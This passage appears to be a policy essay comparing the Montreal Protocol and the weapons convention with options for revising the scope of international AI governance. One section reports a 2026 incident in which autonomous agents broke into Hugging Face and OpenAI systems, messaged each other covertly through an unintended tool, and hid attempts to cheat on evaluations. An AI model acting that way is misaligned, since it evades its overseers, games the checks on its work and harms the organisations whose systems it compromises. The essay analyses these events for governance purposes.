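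A 1987 draft by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, included an option to wait for the first scientific review before deciding whether to freeze halons. Governments instead put halons on the list straight away, with nothing stricter than a freeze, and could then use adjustments to phase them out. If they had waited, they would first have needed an amendment to add halons to the list. The drafters of an AI standard could likewise list a risk they don't yet understand well, such as loss of control, with only a duty to report incidents, and add stricter duties later by majority vote.

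### Which of its advantages AI lacks

The chemicals the Protocol controls are easy to measure. Each country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by a number for how much ozone that chemical destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of halon 1301 as 10, so anyone with the figures can work out whether a country is within its limit. AI has no such unit, because although regulators can count the operations used to train a model, the danger per operation changes as training methods improve.

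Companies could also replace CFCs at a reasonable cost. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. Some AI red lines have a rough equivalent, since a company whose model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen will keep nearly all its customers. A ban on models that can carry out severe cyberattacks has no such equivalent, because defenders are paying for the same ability. Substitutes can also cause problems. HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs, damage the ozone layer too, and governments had to phase them out.

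AI most resembles the CFCs regulated under the Montreal Protocol in having few producers, because few companies can build a frontier model. But anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, whereas making CFCs required a factory.

The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* emphasises that both rich and poor countries accepted commitments that were binding, measurable and tied to dates. No international agreement on AI has all three qualities. An AI body could still copy the Protocol's reviews and voting rules, which don't depend on a physical measure such as tonnes. However, its members would argue more about whether the evidence justified a change.

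### The weapons convention

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was also meant to grow. Governments add a protocol to this general treaty for each kind of weapon, and in 1995 they added one banning blinding lasers. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, states that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol deals with explosives left behind after wars, but it doesn't ban any weapon.

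The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair wrote a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

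Ahead of a review conference in November 2026, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, offered a slower timetable ending in 2028, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports. A clear majority backed his proposal early in the conference, but its wording grew weaker as the week went on. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the main changes:

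- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which few of them seemed able to define.
- Overnight, the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions.
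- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument. They will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and any party can still block the protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but admitted that the glass might also be half empty. Progress has been slow, since three years of work have made the mandate only a little stronger than the one from 2023. The experts must now produce an instrument and not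 just elements of one.

Consensus is only part of the explanation. Russia and the United States are developing these weapons, and a majority vote wouldn't have made either country give them up. Both could have refused to ratify the protocol, as they refused to join the landmine treaty that other countries negotiated outside the CCW in the 1990s. The United States had just agreed with China to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, so it probably objected more to a binding rule than to the idea. Votes worked under the Montreal Protocol partly because governments had accepted the voting rule before they knew what they would vote on, and partly because the Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it.

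The record therefore supports starting with a narrow scope only if the founding text lets a majority widen it later. Without that rule, any government that prefers the narrow scope can block any expansion.

### Writing the revision clause

Fixed review dates are the simplest option, because everyone can prepare for them and nobody has to admit that something has gone wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, updated a list that researchers had agreed on in 2025 to reflect more capable AI agents and growing misuse. The list was fairly easy to revise because it binds nobody. The Montreal Protocol's four-year review interval would be much too long for AI.

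Reviews held only on fixed dates will miss a sudden change, so a body also needs triggers for an early review. A good trigger is public and hard to dispute, such as two national safety institutes reporting the same unlisted danger, or every new model passing a test meant to identify the dangerous ones. A company should not be able to prevent a review by withholding its data. Under the Montreal Protocol, any party may request an extra meeting, which takes place if a third of the parties support the request within six months. An AI body could adopt the same rule but shorten the period to two weeks.

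Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only once the consequences of inaction are too severe. If so, an advisory body should draft changes to its scope before a crisis, because governments may not stay interested long enough for experts to write them from scratch.

#### Who may propose a change

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels report and governments decide what to change. Proposed adjustments must circulate at least six months before the meeting where governments decide on them, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after governments receive notice of it, so even an uncontested one takes about a year. Drafters of an AI agreement could shorten both periods for test methods and keep them for prohibitions, which companies and legislators need more time to prepare for.

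Experts should be able to put a subject on the agenda, because governments may prefer to ignore it. A non-prescriptive body could do this without recommending a rule, by reporting that a serious incident fell outside the current list and requiring governments to discuss it. Companies should be free to submit evidence, but they should not propose dropping a duty that applies to them.

#### What majority decides

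The 1987 condition on consumption gave large users a great deal of power. In London, governments replaced it with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among all other countries, according to the amendment on UNEP's website.

The choice of voting rule would matter even more for AI. Suppose a vote to change a threshold needed the support of countries with at least half of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The United States has well over half, so it could block any change alone. China could not, and would be very unlikely to accept such a rule. Requiring separate majorities of developed and developing countries would be fairer, but the country with most of the frontier developers might ignore the resulting threshold. No voting rule solves this problem, but it matters less for an advisory body because its texts aren't binding. Such a body can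 publish what two-thirds of its members support, along with the objections of the rest.

#### How a standard ends

The 1987 text also allowed governments to remove a chemical from the list. AI standards will need removals more often, because tests become too easy and a threshold based on computing power covers more and more ordinary models. A sunset clause, under which a standard expires on a set date unless members renew it, suits tests and computing thresholds. It is dangerous for prohibitions, because if renewal needs consensus, one government could end a ban on helping terrorists build weapons by refusing to agree. A body should also publish a replacement before it withdraws a test, since laws and contracts may still refer to the old one.

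### The UN Panel's first thematic brief

The UN Panel has already shown that it can respond quickly to an event. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems were active between May and July 2026, and no human directed the individual steps. The Panel published its brief on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the activity ended in July.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could work this fast because it studied a single case that others had already investigated. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the research group METR and wider studies. The panel also released an unedited version, which it plans to update. This is a sensible approach to an urgent subject, as long as readers can later see what changed.

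*UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool that wasn't designed for communication between agents. Some agents concealed their attempts to cheat on the evaluations. The Panel concluded that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions.

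The Panel's mandate is non-prescriptive, so it could not tell governments to require incident reports or tell OpenAI to change how it trains agents. Instead, it described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the agents did what their training and surroundings encouraged, and that the Panel presented a company's failure as a technical mystery. Tucker and colleagues wanted more attention to legal liability, which the Panel discussed mainly in terms of its difficulties, such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. The criticism is partly fair. The Panel did acknowledge the security failures, and it could not have recommended liability or a new training method. But it chose how much space to give each option, and it could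 have given liability more. Tucker and colleagues also ask why the Panel picked this incident. Published criteria for when an event deserves a brief would answer that and give the Panel a trigger of the kind described above.

The brief also contains evidence for changing the scope, since the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents. A standard that tests one model at a time could easily miss hundreds of agents working together. The procedure for using this advice is much slower than the advice itself, because the Global Dialogue next meets about eight months after the brief appeared.

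### Signs that the scope is wrong

Serious incidents that fall outside the list are the clearest sign that a scope is too narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face might have fallen outside the scope of a body that had adopted the IDAIS scientists' five red lines. Their line on cyberattacks covers only attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm, and none of the five mentions agents that communicate secretly. A single case doesn't justify rewriting the list, since every list leaves something out. A body could keep a public record of the serious incidents it excluded and review its scope if, for example, they outnumbered the included ones for a year.

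A scope that is too broad tends to produce late reports and vague text. Lateness can also come from a shortage of staff, but if a body's short briefs arrive on time and only the full report is late, the range of subjects is the more likely cause. Vagueness is harder to measure, but an editor can look for sentences that would have been just as true two years earlier or that no government would dispute. If a chapter consists mostly of these, the body should drop the subject, leave it to another organisation or give it to a working group with enough time.

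Both problems can occur together. A report may cover seven subjects briefly and still miss the incident that people are asking about. A brief on that incident would then be better than adding an eighth subject to the report, which would leave less space for each of the others.

### The decisions of 2027

The Global Dialogue of May 2027 will take place in New York alongside a UN forum on science and technology. It can last at most two days, which have to cover a session for senior government representatives, the Panel's annual report and thematic discussions.

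The common understandings that the co-chairs must seek could be as general as the summary of the first Dialogue. They would be more useful if they named a few subjects, such as reporting incidents that involve agents, and set a date for the next step on each. The co-chairs will probably look for consensus, so the wording could weaken much as it did at the weapons conference. Less is at stake here, though, because the result won't bind anyone.

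The understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, in the UN General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may also decide at that review whether the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Assembly set no expiry date, so both bodies presumably carry on if it does nothing.

Unlike the parties to the weapons convention, the Assembly can decide by vote, as it did when it appointed the Panel's members over American opposition. It could renew the terms unchanged, end them, or let the Panel compare specific policy options when governments ask. It could also remove the military exclusion. Russia and the United States would resist this, and although a majority could outvote them, it couldn't make them share information about their weapons.

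The resolution provides for no review after 2027. If the Assembly keeps the two bodies, it could add regular reviews and a way for governments to call an early one. Without these changes, anyone who later wants to change the Panel's scope will have to persuade governments to reopen the resolution.
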